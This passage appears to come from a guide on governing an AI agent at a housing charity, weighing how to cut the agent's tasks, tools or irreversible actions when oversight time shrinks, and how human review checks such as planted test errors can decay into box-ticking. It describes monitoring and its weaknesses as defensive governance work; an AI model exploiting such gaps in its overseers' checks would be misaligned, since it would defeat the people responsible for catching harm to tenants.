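Suppose a caseworker leaves, and the charity has two and a half hours a week for oversight instead of four, which is too little for the reduced package. Before dropping a guarantee and accepting more harm, the trustees should consider giving the agent less to do. Based on Partnership on AI's three factors, the charity can choose work with lower stakes, avoid actions that staff can't undo or take away some of the agent's tools.

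The charity could narrow the task by stopping the agent from answering questions about evictions. This would save 88 minutes of reading and testing, but caseworkers would spend five hours writing the 20 replies themselves. Narrowing works best when another organisation, such as a law centre, can take the work.

The charity could remove an action that is hard to undo. The agent could be limited to adding notes to a case record, marked as its own, without changing existing entries. Caseworkers would have to check a note before relying on it, but the charity would no longer need its guarantee on case records. Dropping the 29 weekly reviews would reduce the total to 122 minutes, leaving 28 minutes for seven random reviews, which might still reveal a harm nobody had listed.

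**The system could write only drafts**, which a caseworker reads and sends. With two and a half hours a week, staff could handle 37 drafts at four minutes each, so this suits a small number of important letters. It's safe only if the caseworker checks the facts instead of simply approving the draft.

**Not deploying** is the right decision when a harm is serious, nobody can check for it in time and the system can't do its job without risking it. If the farm workers' group wanted its assistant to calculate medicine doses, a guard model that missed one dangerous answer in five wouldn't be good enough, and no person could catch the answers it missed.

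Deciding not to deploy also has drawbacks, because people may wait longer for help and staff may turn to tools that nobody oversees, as they did at FinCo when approvals took months. The trustees should tell staff which tools they may use instead, and record what would have to change before the trustees reconsider.

### Minimums that become ceilings, and box-ticking

The trustees can easily come to treat the minimum as a limit. Once they have approved a package that takes four hours a week, they have little reason to pay for a fifth hour, and they can point to the document if something goes wrong.

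CIS tries to avoid this by presenting its minimum, the first group of safeguards, as a first step. The second group adds 74 safeguards and the third adds 23. CIS also offers small organisations a shorter list of priority actions as a "ladder" to the first group. Many organisations may still stop at the first group, since nothing forces them to continue.

Aviation's time limits are stronger than the charity's 12-month expiry, because an airline can't keep flying a plane with an overdue repair, while the trustees could renew the package without reading it. The FAA can also take away an airline's right to grant itself extensions if the airline abuses it, and nobody has that power over the charity. Publishing the specification would help a little, because tenants and funders could then ask why the list of accepted risks hadn't changed in three years.

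A higher standard wouldn't necessarily protect tenants better. A charity that tried to carry out all the practices in official guidance in four hours a week would probably do most of them badly.

The other danger is box-ticking. The charity's form might show that Adeyemi had read every eviction email for a year, even if he had stopped opening the landlords' notices in March. The specification should therefore record test results such as "found 29 of 29 planted dates", which are evidence that he was checking, instead of "reviewed" followed by his initials.

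Test results can mislead as well. Staff may learn to recognise the invented tenants, or plant only errors they know Adeyemi will catch. The planted dates and the question set also take 26 of the 238 minutes, and a busy manager may want to cut them first because no tenant would notice. The trustees should cut a guarantee before they cut its tests, because they would then at least know which guarantee they had given up.
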